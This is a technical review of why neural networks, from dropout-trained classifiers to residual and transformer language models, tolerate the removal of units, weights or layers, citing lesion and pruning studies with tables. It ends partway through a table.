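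The calculation assumes that the equal inputs already exist. In a larger network, earlier layers have to produce them. *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) studies whether dropout encourages this in networks with one hidden layer and no activation function. The dropout penalty in these networks is *p*/(1 − *p*) times a sum over the hidden units, in which each unit contributes the squared length of its incoming weights times the squared length of its outgoing weights. At the optimum, all the hidden units contribute equally to the sum.

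In the simplest example, two hidden units pass one number from input to output. The first unit uses the weight *u*₁ on both sides and the second uses *u*₂, so the output is (*u*₁² + *u*₂²) times the input. The copy is exact if *u*₁ = 1 and *u*₂ = 0, and also if both are about 0.71. Ordinary training does not favour either solution. The dropout penalty is proportional to *u*₁⁴ + *u*₂⁴, which is 1 for the first solution and 0.5 for the second, so dropout favours the solution that uses both units equally.

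Weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, would not encourage the network to create identical units in this example, because that sum is the same in both solutions. This matters because developers of large language models have mostly given up dropout but still use weight decay. Weight decay does divide weight equally among inputs that are already identical.

Equal importance also doesn't guarantee redundancy. If two hidden units have to pass on two unrelated numbers, dropout can make the units equally important, but the network can't spare either of them. A network needs spare units to hold copies, and it could otherwise use that capacity to represent more features. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, found a sign of copying in networks with activation functions. With dropout, the incoming weights of the hidden units clustered around a few directions,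 so groups of units responded to nearly the same pattern.

The simple penalty doesn't carry over to deep networks. In *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, Helmbold and Long (2016) constructed a small network that outputs 0 when it should output 8, for a squared error of 64. When half of its inputs and hidden units are dropped at random, some of the damaged versions come closer to 8, and the expected error falls to 54. The penalty, which is the difference between the two errors, is −10. They also proved that dropout can produce negative weights even when the task is just to add up the inputs. Negative weights make units depend on one another, because one unit has to cancel part of what another contributes, and dropout was supposed to discourage such dependence. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether dropout makes a real network tolerant of damage.

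### Lesion tests in image networks

El Mhamdi and colleagues trained networks with 48 hidden units on handwritten digits at dropout rates of 0, 10, 20 and 30%. The higher the rate, the less the output changed when units failed. According to their bound, only the networks trained with dropout could lose three units and keep the average error below 0.15. Only those trained at 20 and 30% could lose one unit and keep the error below 0.03.

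*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports a similar effect in a larger image classifier. The baseline network could lose much of its accuracy on one class of images when a single unit was removed. Training with 50% dropout in the last convolutional layer greatly reduced the worst of these losses, but it also lowered overall accuracy by 2% and left fewer units that responded to something a person could name.

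In *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017) lesioned AlexNet, the network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and made dropout famous. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, followed by three dense layers, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. They set random weights to zero in one layer at a time and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five out of 1,000. The intact network scored 0.791.

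| Damaged layer | Weights in the layer | Score with half of them removed |
|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 35,000 | 0.269 |
| Second convolutional | 307,000 | 0.607 |
| Third to fifth convolutional | 442,000 to 885,000 each | at least 0.708 |
| First and second dense | 38 million and 17 million | at least 0.753 |

The two dense layers kept that score even with 80% of their weights removed. Cheney and colleagues found this unsurprising because AlexNet's designers had trained those layers with dropout. But they had no AlexNet trained without dropout for comparison, and the dense layers' size could also explain the result, since they are by far the largest. The third to fifth convolutional layers, which were trained without dropout, did nearly as well with 50% of their weights removed. The result is consistent with dropout protecting a network, but it is weak evidence for it.

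Errors from an early layer pass through more of the network, which could explain why the first layer is so fragile. Cheney and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, because the third, fourth and fifth layers tolerated damage about equally well despite their different positions. They suggest that later layers receive several overlapping versions of the same information, whereas the first layer receives only the raw pixels.

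Removing whole units almost always did more harm than removing the same proportion of weights at random. Removing 30% of the first layer's filters reduced the network's performance by more than 70%. Removing weights at random weakens each unit's input but may leave enough for the unit to work with, while removing a unit deletes everything it computed.

### Protection up to the trained rate

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) argued that dropout should protect a network only against roughly as much damage as it causes in training. A network that stores each piece of information in a single unit could become robust to dropout by copying that information to a few others, but training would not favor more copies than the dropout rate requires. If a network has three copies of something, dropout at 10% removes all three one time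 in 1,000. A random lesion to half of the units removes all three one time in eight, and a lesion to 80% does so about half the time.

To test this, Morcos and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30%. Some networks learned the true labels, while others learned shuffled labels, which they could fit only by memorising every image. The researchers then removed increasing numbers of random units and measured accuracy on the training images. Both kinds of network lost little accuracy until the share of units removed reached the dropout rate used in training. Soon after that point, the memorising networks began to fail, while the networks trained on true labels declined much more slowly. The dropout rate made hardly any difference to how well the true-label networks tolerated the loss of units.

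So what the network had learned mattered more than the dropout rate. Morcos and colleagues found the same without shuffled labels, in 200 networks that had the same architecture and had all learned to classify the same small photographs. The networks differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training examples and the learning rate. The five that did best on new images tolerated losing units better than the five that did worst. Morcos and colleagues suggest that memorising uses more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule, so a random lesion to a network that has memorised its examples is more likely to hit something it needs.

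Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread across a batch of examples, had a clearer effect than dropout. Convolutional networks trained with it were consistently and substantially more tolerant of lesions than those trained without it, and their units were less specialised for single classes of image. Batch normalisation is not designed to prepare a network for missing units, and how it produces this tolerance is less clear than how dropout does.

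### Language models mostly train without dropout

Early transformers routinely used dropout. BERT and GPT-2, two language models from 2018 and 2019, were trained with a dropout rate of 10%. The developers of more recent large models, such as LLaMA, report no dropout. These models usually see each piece of text only once, so they have little opportunity to overfit. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on a single pass through the data, with and without dropout. The models without it predicted text better and scored higher on tests of grammar and question answering. Models that used dropout only for the first 35% of training also did worse than those that never used it.

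Liu and colleagues then tried to change individual facts stored in BERT models, using one editing method that alters weights (MEND) and one that alters activations (ReFT). MEND succeeded slightly more often in models trained without dropout than in models trained with it, while ReFT worked equally well in both. They suspect that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so that an edit to one copy leaves the others intact. They didn't look for the copies directly, and only one of the two methods showed a difference, so the evidence is weak. If they are right, the redundancy that protects a model from lesions would also make deliberate corrections harder.

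A language model trained with dropout does not always tolerate it later. In *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, Caiado and Hahsler (2026) fine-tuned each of 19 small transformers, with 4 million to 355 million parameters, on 800 true-or-false items. They left dropout on during testing and ran every test item 100 times. At a dropout rate of 10%, which is usual for training such models, ten of the 19 did worse than with dropout off. Accuracy fell most in a version of RoBERTa specialised for question answering, from 73.5% to 49.7%, which is about chance. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

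The test set had only 200 items, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the original training from those of the short fine-tuning. Caiado and Hahsler also report that a much higher dropout rate lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points on factual questions but by only 1 on commonsense reasoning, and they conclude that memory depends more on stable representations than reasoning does. But four of the five best models scored between 46% and 54% on the reasoning items even at the 10% rate, which is close to chance, so their accuracy could hardly fall further.

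### Dropping whole layers in training

Dropout can also remove whole layers. *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016) introduced a method that skips a random set of layers for each small batch of training examples, passing the input of a skipped layer to the next. The method was meant to make very deep image networks trainable, and it worked for networks of more than 1,200 layers. It skipped later layers more often than early ones, because later layers rely on the simple features that early layers extract. As a by-product, networks trained this way keep working when engineers skip some of their layers to save time, as *Leveraging Stochastic Depth Training for Adaptive Inference* (2025) confirms.

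*Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) made this tolerance the goal. Its method, LayerDrop, drops whole transformer layers during training so that engineers can later cut the model to any depth without retraining it.

These early transformers were small and were trained on the same text many times. The best evidence for current training methods comes from *Don't Drop Dropout* (Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues, 2026), which reports more than 2,400 experiments on language models with 271 million to 8.2 billion parameters. It recommends a dropout rate that rises steadily from zero at the first layer to a maximum at the last, and that falls during training, reaching zero at the end. In a model with 3.9 billion parameters, the last layer's rate started at 80%, and the average rate over all layers and the whole of training was 20%.

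Elhoushi and colleagues then removed layers from the trained models without retraining them. They measured the loss (the logarithm of perplexity), where lower is better.

| Model | Layer dropout in training | Intact | Every other layer removed | Last quarter removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | no | 1.849 | 4.260 | 3.943 |
| 1.8 billion | yes | 1.836 | 2.282 | 2.329 |
| 3.9 billion | no | 1.732 | 6.446 | 3.834 |
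| 3.9 billion | yes | 1.745 | 2.129 | 2.143 |

With half of its layers removed, the larger model had a perplexity of about 8 if it was trained with layer dropout and about 630 if it was not. The two versions had the same architecture and were almost equally good when intact, so the training method must account for nearly all of this gap.

The protection is still only partial. With every other layer missing, the 3.9-billion-parameter model kept roughly half of its parameters but predicted text only about as well as an intact model an eighth of its original size, which had 503 million parameters and a loss of 2.110. The remaining layers kept the model working, but they didn't fully duplicate what the missing ones did.

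Which layers were dropped in training also affected which removals a network could tolerate. In smaller models, Elhoushi and colleagues compared the rising rates with a scheme that dropped only every other layer. That scheme gave the best protection when they later removed scattered layers from the middle of the network, but none when they removed the final layers. Rising rates protected against both, though less well than the other scheme against scattered removals. The tolerance persisted after the dropout rate had fallen to zero. Models trained with a falling rate tolerated the loss of their final layers about as well as models trained with a constant one, for the same saving in computation.

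Elhoushi and colleagues dropped only layers and blocks, so their results don't show whether dropping single neurons or attention heads would make large language models tolerate losing them. A model that can do without half of its layers might still depend on a few neurons in the layers that remain.

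## Why can residual networks lose a whole layer when plain networks cannot?

Many residual networks can lose a layer even without layer dropout, which prepares a network for missing layers. Each block in a residual network adds its output to its input. In a plain network, each layer's output replaces its input, so removing one layer usually ruins the result.

Suppose a residual block receives the number 10 and adds 1. Without that block, the next one receives 10, which is close to the 11 it received in training. A plain layer might instead turn 10 into −3, and the next layer would learn weights suited to inputs around −3. Without the plain layer, the next one receives 10, and its weights are wrong for that input.

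### Counting the paths

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, explained the difference by listing the routes from input to output. Take a residual network with two blocks, *f*₁ and *f*₂, and an input *y*₀. The first block gives

*y*₁ = *y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀),

and the second gives

*y*₂ = *y*₁ + *f*₂(*y*₁) = *y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀) + *f*₂(*y*₀ + *f*₁(*y*₀)).

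The input can reach the output by four paths: around both blocks, through *f*₁ alone, through *f*₂ alone, or through *f*₁ and then *f*₂. If the blocks were linear, the last term would split into *f*₂(*y*₀) + *f*₂(*f*₁(*y*₀)), and the output would be a sum of four terms, one for each path. Real blocks are not linear, so the last term doesn't generally split this way.

Each additional block doubles the number of paths, because every path can go through it or around it. A network with *n* blocks therefore has 2ⁿ paths. Deleting *f*₁ from the example leaves *y*₀ + *f*₂(*y*₀), which has two of the original four paths. Deleting any one block from a larger network also leaves half of its paths. The plain version computes *f*₂(*f*₁(*y*₀)). Its only path crosses every layer, so deleting any layer breaks it.

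Losing one block breaks half of the paths, mostly long ones. A path that crosses *x* of the *n* blocks avoids a randomly chosen block with probability 1 − *x*/*n*. In a network of 54 blocks, losing one block leaves intact 91% of the paths that cross 5 blocks, 69% of those that cross 17, and half of those that cross 27, the average length.

Veit and colleagues found that training relies on the short paths. The gradient, the correction signal that passes back through the network during training, shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it crossed. Nearly all of it arrived along paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network with only 23 of its 54 blocks active in each batch, so that paths averaged about 11.5 blocks. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for a network trained with all blocks active, and the difference was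 not statistically significant.

### Deleting layers from image networks

For their lesion study, Veit and colleagues trained two networks to classify small photographs into ten classes. One was a plain 15-layer VGG-type network, and the other was a residual network with 110 layers arranged in 54 blocks. Deleting any single layer from the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting a single block from the residual network usually made no noticeable difference.

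The exceptions were the blocks that shrink the image. Their output has a different size from their input, so the shortcut around them can't pass the input on unchanged. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, gave similar results. Neither residual network was trained with stochastic depth, and adding it improved the tolerance only slightly.

When Veit and colleagues deleted several blocks at random, the error rose smoothly, as it does when networks are removed from a voting ensemble. With ten blocks deleted, the error was about 20%, roughly three times the intact network's, and with twenty deleted, performance fell steeply. Deleting ten blocks leaves only 0.1% of all paths through the network, but 34% of those that cross 5 blocks and 1.5% of those that cross 17. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error gradually.

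The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcuts, because one layer is a larger share of a 15-layer network than one block is of a 54-block network. Counting paths also can't predict which blocks matter most, since every block lies on exactly half of the paths, yet the image-shrinking blocks mattered more than others. The shortcuts let the signal bypass a missing block, but how much the network loses depends on what that block contributed.

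### Resetting layers instead of deleting them

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, erased what a layer had learned without removing it. They either restored the layer's initial random weights or gave it new random weights from the same distribution.

In a plain network with three hidden layers that recognised handwritten digits, replacing any layer's weights with new random ones reduced accuracy to chance. Resetting a layer to its original starting weights caused a large loss only in the first layer. What the later layers had learned therefore mattered little, but their original random weights were still necessary because training had fitted the other layers around them. Plain VGG networks showed a similar pattern, with the critical layers near the input.

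The critical blocks in residual networks were spread throughout the network. Blocks that tolerated being reset to their initial weights generally tolerated new random weights too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the shortcut carries most of the signal. The table gives error rates for networks of 50 and 152 layers. The averages leave out the first block of each stage, where the image changes size.

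| Network | Task | Intact | One block reset, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 layers | small photographs | 8.40% | 9.77% |
| 152 layers | small photographs | 8.54% | 8.74% |
| 50 layers | ImageNet | 34.74% | 38.54% |
| 152 layers | ImageNet | 31.74% | 32.42% |

The deeper network lost less on both tasks, as expected if each of its blocks does a smaller share of the computation. Unlike the networks Veit and colleagues used, these had no batch normalisation, so residual blocks can be expendable without it.

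Networks that could lose any one of these blocks generally could not lose all of them at once. When Zhang and colleagues reset all the expendable blocks to their starting weights together, the deeper residual networks performed badly. Resetting every other block worked much better, and allowed about half of the layers to be reset together. In another test, they removed the expendable blocks before training. The error on small photographs was 9.23%, not far above that of the full networks, but on ImageNet, a harder task, it was 41.50%, compared with 31.74% for the full 152-layer network.

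### Where a transformer normalises its stream

Transformers are residual networks too, but they differ in where they apply layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers at each position to a standard size. If *x* is the residual stream, *F* is an attention or MLP block and LN is the normalisation, the two main designs are

Post-LN: *x*′ = LN(*x* + *F*(*x*))

Pre-LN: *x*′ = *x* + *F*(LN(*x*)).

The original transformer used Post-LN, while most large language models use Pre-LN. Pre-LN lets the residual stream bypass each block unchanged, but under Post-LN even a path that skips every block passes through every normalisation.

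The placement of layer normalization affects how much each block can change the stream. Suppose that every block adds a vector of length 1, at right angles to everything already there. Under Pre-LN, the stream has length √*n* after *n* blocks. After 4 blocks its length is 2, so the next block adds a vector half as long as the stream. After 100 blocks its length is 10, and the next vector is only a tenth as long. Later blocks therefore change the stream proportionally less. Losing an early block does more harm than losing a later one, because its output makes up a large part of what the next few blocks receive.

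Under Post-LN, normalisation returns the residual stream to the same length after every block. If that length is 1, each new output is as large as all earlier contributions combined. Each normalisation also multiplies the earlier contributions by 1/√2, so after ten more blocks a contribution has shrunk to 1/32 of its size.

In real networks, blocks produce outputs of different lengths. *SiameseNorm* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the residual stream of a 1.3-billion-parameter Pre-LN model grew almost exponentially with depth. Later blocks therefore need ever larger outputs to keep the same proportional influence, which the paper argues is hard to achieve through training.

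Post-LN avoids the growth but is harder to train, because the gradient passes back through every normalisation and can vanish or explode. Li and colleagues' Post-LN model failed to converge at a learning rate that worked for Pre-LN. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) made Post-LN stable by changing the shortcut, and trained networks with more than 1,000 layers.

Researchers call the weak contribution of later layers in Pre-LN models the curse of depth. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, measured it in models with 12 to 32 layers that they trained in the same way. They replaced each layer with the linear function that best imitated it and counted the layer as useful if the loss rose by more than 10%. The useful share fell from 75% of layers in the shallowest model to 53% in the deepest. A table in the same paper gives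 different counts, 12 useful layers out of 12 and 18 out of 32, but also shows a decline. The deepest model predicted text slightly better, with a perplexity of 13.47 compared with 13.72, but had about 2.5 times as many parameters.

### Growth also dilutes errors

The same growth can protect a network from disturbances. The next block normalises its input, so an error's effect on it depends on the error's size relative to the stream. If the error grows by half while the stream doubles in length, that relative size falls to three quarters of its earlier value.

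Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, added a small disturbance to the input of several models and measured the squared relative error at each layer. They then calculated its ratio from each layer to the next, so a ratio below 1 means the relative error shrank. In GPT-2-small, the first layer increased the squared length of the residual stream 123-fold but the squared error only about 31-fold, a ratio of 0.25. All 11 of the model's layer-to-layer ratios were below 1.

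The relative error shrank less consistently in larger models, at only 17 of 31 steps in Mistral-7B and 18 of 35 in Qwen3-8B. Shrinking errors also didn't predict which models would tolerate damage. Removing half of the weights multiplied the perplexity of GPT-2-small by 120, but that of Mistral-7B by only 11. The measurements also concern small disturbances at the input, while removing a layer causes a larger one partway through the network. Dilution probably helps residual networks survive lesions, but it can't be the main reason that some survive better than others.

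### Removing and rearranging layers in language models

Many middle layers of language models can be removed one at a time with little damage. Basu and colleagues did this with LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers and an intact perplexity of 5.47. Removing any one of 21 of the 31 layers they tested raised perplexity by less than 0.5, and the smallest increase was 0.22. The choice of layers matters much more when several are removed together. In Mistral-7B, removing four carefully chosen layers raised perplexity from 6.31 to 8.2, while removing the last four raised it to 62.3. Removing three random sets of four layers gave perplexities from 8.7 to 134.7.

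Rearranging layers shows which paths the model depends on. In *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025) changed stretches of layers in Llama 2 7B without retraining it. The unmodified model had a perplexity of 6.2 on their own test text. Shuffling ten consecutive layers, from 15 to 25, raised it to 9.1. Running layers 17 to 27 in parallel, so that all received the same input and their outputs were summed, raised it to 9.3. Removing a stretch of layers did serious damage sooner than shuffling it or running it in parallel.

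Counting paths helps explain this result. If each layer counts as one block, a stretch of ten layers has 1,024 paths. Running the ten in parallel leaves only 11, one around the whole stretch and one through each layer. Removing the stretch leaves a single path. With the layers in parallel, the model kept much of its ability even though no path crossed more than one of them, which suggests that they depend only loosely on one another's output. Its perplexity of 9.3 was still about 50% higher than the original, so the missing paths did contribute something.

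Calvo González and colleagues had more success when they ran layers in parallel pairs, one pair after another. Pairing layers 4 through 29 cut the number of sequential steps from 32 to 19, and the model still reached a perplexity of 9.1. Pairing removes only the order within each pair, so the model keeps most of its broad order.

### Why neighbouring layers should not go together

Depth pruning removes whole layers to make a model faster, and its methods usually estimate which layers are best to remove. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) instead tested combinations of layers exhaustively. They divided four language models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters into pairs of adjacent layers and evaluated each model with every combination of up to six pairs removed (up to four in the largest model), about 53,000 pruned models in all.

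Let *c*(*i*) be the increase in loss when group *i* is missing, and *c*(*i*, *j*) the increase when both *i* and *j* are. The interaction between the two groups is

*c*(*i*, *j*) − *c*(*i*) − *c*(*j*).

It is zero if the separate losses simply add up, and positive if removing both does extra harm.

Each model had three to five critical groups, usually including the first, whose removal alone more than doubled perplexity. The interaction between these groups was strongly negative, because removing one had already done most of the possible damage. Other groups interacted positively, meaning that removing two together did more harm than their separate effects would predict. This extra harm was largest for close neighbours, faded over about 3 to 6 layers, depending on the model, and was close to zero beyond 10.

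When four or more groups were removed, the best choice in every model was therefore to spread the removals over two or three separate stretches. Removing one continuous block instead gave a perplexity 18% to 588% higher. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that image networks tolerate resetting alternate blocks better than resetting all the expendable blocks together. Su and colleagues also replaced each missing layer with its average output, and the interaction remained, so the extra harm came from losing what the layers compute for each particular input.

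A simple repair changes which layers are best to remove. When Su and colleagues replaced each missing stretch of layers with a single linear function fitted to imitate its overall effect, the best layers to remove usually formed one continuous block, or close to it. With 12 of its 32 layers missing, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 84.2 at best without repair and 35.1 at best with it, compared with 13.7 when intact. A linear function can thus reproduce a good part of what neighbouring layers do together, but far from all of it.

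Layers that seem unnecessary for predicting ordinary text can be essential for answering exam questions, so low perplexity after a removal doesn't mean that the model has kept its other abilities. When Su and colleagues chose layers to keep perplexity low, they removed middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B. The repaired models then scored only 24% to 28% on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions on which guessing scores 25%. Removing a quarter of each model's layers, all from its deeper part, instead left scores of 67.1% and 68.4%.

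### Are the expendable layers just idle?

A network may tolerate the loss of a layer because the layer does little. Lesion tolerance would then indicate wasted capacity, and changes that make the later layers do more should make the network more fragile.

Li and colleagues tested a design that does this, called SiameseNorm. It keeps two copies of the stream, normalises one after every block as in Post-LN, and lets the other grow as in Pre-LN. Each block reads both copies and adds its output to both. At 1.3 billion parameters, the intact model had a perplexity of 10.43, compared with 10.84 for an ordinary Pre-LN model. Removing a single layer consistently raised the loss more in SiameseNorm than in the Pre-LN model.

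The idle-layer explanation predicts this, but there is another possible reason. The normalised copy of the stream doesn't grow, so it dilutes a disturbance less, and removing a layer's output would leave a larger gap even if that output carried no more information. Li and colleagues' tests at different depths suggest that the layers do contribute more. With the parameter count held at about 390 million, the advantage over Pre-LN rose from 1.32 points of perplexity at 10 layers to 2.04 at 80.

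Cleaner evidence comes from models that share one architecture and differ only in how they reached their final depth. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that had all 24 layers from the start with one that began shallow and gained copies of its middle layers, four at a time, during training. Both had 1.7 billion parameters and predicted text about equally well, but the model grown by the better of two methods scored 18.6% on mathematical word problems, compared with 13.8% for the model trained at full depth.

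Skipping late layers hurt the grown models considerably more than the ordinary model. On a simple arithmetic task, the ordinary model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown ones kept improving until the last layer. The training procedure can therefore change how well the same architecture tolerates losing its late layers.

However, the grown models were more robust when Kapl and colleagues swapped blocks of eight consecutive layers in the middle of the network. The ordinary model's performance fell to chance, while the grown models stayed above it. Growing by copying seems to have produced interchangeable blocks that do similar jobs. The order of layers within a block still mattered, since reversing four consecutive layers hurt a grown model more than swapping blocks did. A model can thus depend heavily on a layer being present but much less on its block's position.

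*DEPTHBENCH* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten designs at about 400 million parameters, with the deeper models made narrower. Going from 16 to 32 layers raised the loss of the Pre-LN model from 2.759 to 2.782, but lowered the loss of two other designs. Hyper-connections, which replace the single residual stream with several that exchange information, went from 2.729 to 2.699. Full attention residuals, in which each layer takes a weighted mixture of all earlier outputs, went from 2.751 to 2.718.

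Wang and colleagues tested whether late layers influenced one another by skipping a layer and measuring how much the outputs of later layers changed. Among layers after the first quarter of the network, the effect was strong in about 1% of pairs under Pre-LN, 7% with hyper-connections and 16% with full attention residuals. Swapping two late layers also did substantial damage far more often in the two newer designs than under Pre-LN.

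Wang and colleagues conclude that layers can do distinct and useful work without each being indispensable. If only idle layers were expendable, full attention residuals and hyper-connections should both tolerate the loss of a layer less well than Pre-LN. With full attention residuals, accuracy on a set of school science questions did depend on more of the layers. But hyper-connections gave results much like Pre-LN's, in that losing the first layer did great harm and losing a later one usually did little.

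The evidence for that conclusion is limited, because accuracy on one multiple-choice test can miss damage that the loss would reveal. Still, idleness seems to explain only part of the tolerance. The large interactions that Su and colleagues found between neighbouring layers also suggest this, because removing idle layers together would do no damage. Lesion results from ordinary Pre-LN models may not apply to newer models such as Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, which use designs related to attention residuals and hyper-connections.

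### Conflicting results on LayerNorm scaling

If later layers are weak because the stream grows, slowing that growth should strengthen them. LayerNorm scaling is meant to slow the growth by dividing the normalised input of layer *ℓ* by √*ℓ*, so that later layers add less to the stream. Sun and colleagues, who invented the method, reported that later layers then contributed more.

Later studies found little or no such benefit. Kapl and colleagues found that computation extended less far into the later layers with LayerNorm scaling than in the ordinary model. The method lowered the loss slightly at 360 million parameters, from 2.18 to 2.16, but not at 1.7 billion. At the larger size, the model using it scored worse on word problems but better on synthetic reasoning tasks (44.4% compared with 34.8%). Wang and colleagues found that models with LayerNorm scaling gained little from extra depth,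 and that their late layers influenced one another as little as those of Pre-LN models.

The learning rate could account for some of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues tuned the rate for each design and found that LayerNorm scaling worked best at a rate five times as high as Pre-LN did, so a comparison that uses one rate for both may favour one of them. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that at one shared learning rate, models with LayerNorm scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary Pre-LN models kept improving up to 256. LayerNorm scaling still broke down with depth when each method had its own best rate. On present evidence, slowing the growth of the stream isn't enough to make later layers useful, so that growth is unlikely to be the only cause of their weakness.

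### Other families of architecture

Mixture-of-experts models have several alternative MLP blocks in a layer and send each piece of text through only a few of them. Muhtar and colleagues compared these models with dense ones, which use all their parameters for every piece of text, at 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. The stream grew less in the mixture-of-experts models, and their layers contributed more. If the pattern from SiameseNorm and the grown models holds, mixture-of-experts models should tolerate the loss of a whole layer less well than dense models.

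Comparisons between already-trained models can't show whether state-space models such as Mamba are more tolerant of damage than transformers, because the models differ in size, training data and much else. When Basu and colleagues removed half of the weights from two transformers of the same width, perplexity rose 11-fold in Mistral-7B and almost 43,000-fold in Qwen3-8B. A gap between a single transformer and a single state-space model is therefore weak evidence about either architecture. The comparison of MambaVision with attention-only classifiers has the same weakness. A fair test would require training both kinds of model at the same size on the same data before removing anything.

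## Why can most weights be pruned when the loss of a few neurons is fatal?

How many weights engineers can prune depends on how they choose which to remove. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the weights closest to zero, regardless of the size of their inputs. Suppose one weight is 0.1 and its input is usually around 50, while another is 1 and its input is usually around 0.5. Magnitude pruning removes the smaller weight, which changes the next unit's input by about 5. Removing the larger one would change it by only about 0.5. Activation-aware methods such as Wanda avoid this mistake by running sample text through the model and scoring each weight by its size times the typical size of its input.

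The score used to choose which weights to prune can make the same network look fragile or robust. Basu and colleagues found that, within a layer, naive pruning did about 600 times as much damage when applied to the most sensitive weight matrix as to the least sensitive one. With Wanda, the ratio was only between 3 and 7. They also found that Qwen3-8B's perplexity rose almost 43,000-fold when they removed half of its weights, but they chose those weights with a simplified version of Wanda that uses no sample text, and they warn that it inflates the absolute damage.

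### How much can go before accuracy breaks

Early transformers seemed to have a lot of spare capacity. In 2020, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues found that about 85% of the neurons in BERT and XLNet were redundant, and that they could remove at least 92% when they needed the model for only one task. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) cited this result but found much less spare capacity in newer models that have to write out whole solutions.

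Siam and colleagues pruned four Qwen2.5 models, two specialised for mathematics and two for writing code. They recorded how active each MLP neuron was on prompts from the model's own task and on prompts from reading comprehension and everyday conversation. A neuron's score was the difference between its average activity on the two sets of prompts, divided by the standard deviation of its activity. They deleted the lowest-scoring 5% to 35% of neurons from every layer. They tested each model immediately after pruning and again after fine-tuning it on about 7,000 examples of its task. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning.

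| Neurons removed | Maths, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 5% | 93.3, then 93.1 | 82.5, then 82.6 | 81.7, then 82.9 | 47.6, then 48.8 |
| 20% | 85.7, then 88.3 | 68.9, then 74.4 | 65.9, then 78.1 | 32.9, then 44.5 |
| 35% | 57.9, then 73.8 | 22.4, then 51.3 | 43.3, then 68.3 | 6.7, then 31.1 |

Siam and colleagues place the limit at 15% to 20%, beyond which the losses grow faster, but this is only a rough guide. The smaller code model had lost a quarter of its accuracy when 5% of its neurons were removed, while the larger mathematics model's accuracy fell most steeply between 25% and 30%.

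Pruned models also often failed to stop writing and repeated the same symbols until they reached the length limit, a failure that accuracy does not measure. In the larger mathematics model, this happened in 2.4% of answers with 10% of neurons removed, 16.9% with 15% removed and 99.7% with 30% removed. The model still scored 68.7% with 30% removed, because it often gave the right answer before it began to repeat itself.

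Fine-tuning recovered much of the lost accuracy and nearly always reduced the repetition. With 35% of its neurons missing, the larger code model regained 25 percentage points of accuracy but remained 17 points below the original. These gains reflect relearning rather than tolerance of the damage, and they don't show that the model's other abilities came back.

In the same experiment, the harm depended heavily on which neurons were removed. Random pruning did more harm than removing low-scoring neurons at every pruning level. Removing the highest-scoring 10% reduced accuracy on the model's own task to nearly zero, while its answers in conversation and reading comprehension changed comparatively little. But the score measures how specific a neuron is to the task, so a neuron that is heavily used on every kind of text can score low. A better score might allow engineers to remove more neurons.

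### Harder tasks leave less to remove

The limit also depends on what the network has learned. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with 64 hidden units to tell two handwritten digits apart. The hard task used the two digits that look most alike, 7 and 9, and the easy task used the two that look least alike. They then removed connections without retraining, starting with the smallest weights. Across 100 trained copies, accuracy fell much sooner on the hard task than on the easy one.

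In another test, Jankowski and colleagues replaced every weight with +1 or −1, keeping only its sign. Networks trained on the easy task still worked, while those trained on the hard task dropped to chance. Removing the connections with the smallest original weights then abruptly restored the hard-task networks' performance. At some pruning levels, they did better than networks that kept their original weight values and had as many connections removed. Giving every weight a size of 1 makes those that were close to zero count as much as the rest, so removing them probably removes noise.

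These networks are tiny and classified inputs into only two classes. But the easy and hard versions had the same architecture, so architecture alone can't determine how much can be pruned. This agrees with what Morcos and colleagues found when they compared networks that had memorised their examples with networks that had learned a rule.

### Searching for the neurons that matter most

Pruning removes what seems least important, whereas Qin and colleagues searched for the most important neurons in 21 language models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They took a text of 30 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) and added random noise to the model's input 100 times. They ranked every neuron by how much its activation changed on average. Then, starting with the top neuron, they silenced one more at a time until perplexity had risen tenfold. The table shows some of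 the results on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Neurons silenced | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
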